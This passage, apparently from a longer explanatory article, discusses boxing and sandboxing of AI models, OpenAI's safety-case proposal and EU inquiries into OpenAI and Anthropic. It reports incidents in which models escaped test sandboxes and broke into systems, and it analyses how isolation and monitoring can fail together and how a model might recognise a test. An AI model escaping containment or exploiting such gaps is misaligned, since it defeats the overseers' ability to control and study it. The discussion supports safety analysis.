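OpenAI has also begun to document why it thinks a training run is safe. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability may bring behaviour that nobody predicted. A safety case can address a particular system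 in a particular box, as the reply to the halting argument recommends, but it provides evidence rather than mathematical proof.

### The European Commission's response

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

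The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier, citing people familiar with the matter, that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

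It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' models got out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. A research exemption is harder to justify when, as here, the systems get out of the laboratory.

### Boxing as a partial safeguard

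The modest case for boxing is that a box can hold a weaker system long enough to study it, and can limit the damage if other safeguards fail. Few defenders claim that a box could hold a superintelligence forever. Bostrom's classification of safeguards, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, groups boxing with other ways of limiting a system's power, such as giving it worse hardware or data, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Methods that try to give the system better motives form a separate category. OpenAI likewise describes security, monitoring and alignment (making systems behave as people intend) as safeguards that reinforce one another.

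Adding monitoring to isolation can make unnoticed failures rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and monitoring misses one failure in ten. If the two are independent, an unnoticed failure happens once in 10,000 runs, or about ten times in 100,000 runs, compared with 100 times without monitoring.

However, the layers may not be independent. If everyone believes a machine is offline, they have little reason to watch it for internet traffic, so one mistake can disable both safeguards. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where neither the company nor its partner knew about the open connection. Anthropic says better checks beforehand and real-time monitoring would have helped reveal it.

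Laboratories also run so many tests that rare failures become likely. In six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501, a model got out and broke into something. At that rate, a laboratory that ran the same number of tests again would have only about a 0.2% chance of seeing no break-ins, if the runs were independent. The rate could also understate how often the box was open, because it leaves out runs in which the model could have got out but didn't break into anything.

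The case against partial boxing is strongest where systems improve quickly. A box that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and its record will look good until it first fails. Isolation and monitoring are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company with competitors has reasons to accept a cheaper box, or to connect the system to more things to make it more useful.

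Critics can also argue that a sealed test reveals little about how a model would behave outside it, particularly if the model recognises the test. A more realistic test might reveal more, but Anthropic points out that giving a model internet access brings its own risks. These objections are good reasons not to rely on a sandbox alone, but weaker reasons not to use one. Without a sandbox, the model in OpenAI's September incident would have had open access to the internet instead of a route to one chatbot.

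A sandbox needs to be more secure when the model inside it runs without other safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in July's three reported incidents. It leaves them off in these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. Turning them on would make a containment failure less dangerous, but the test would no longer measure the abilities the company needs to know about before release.
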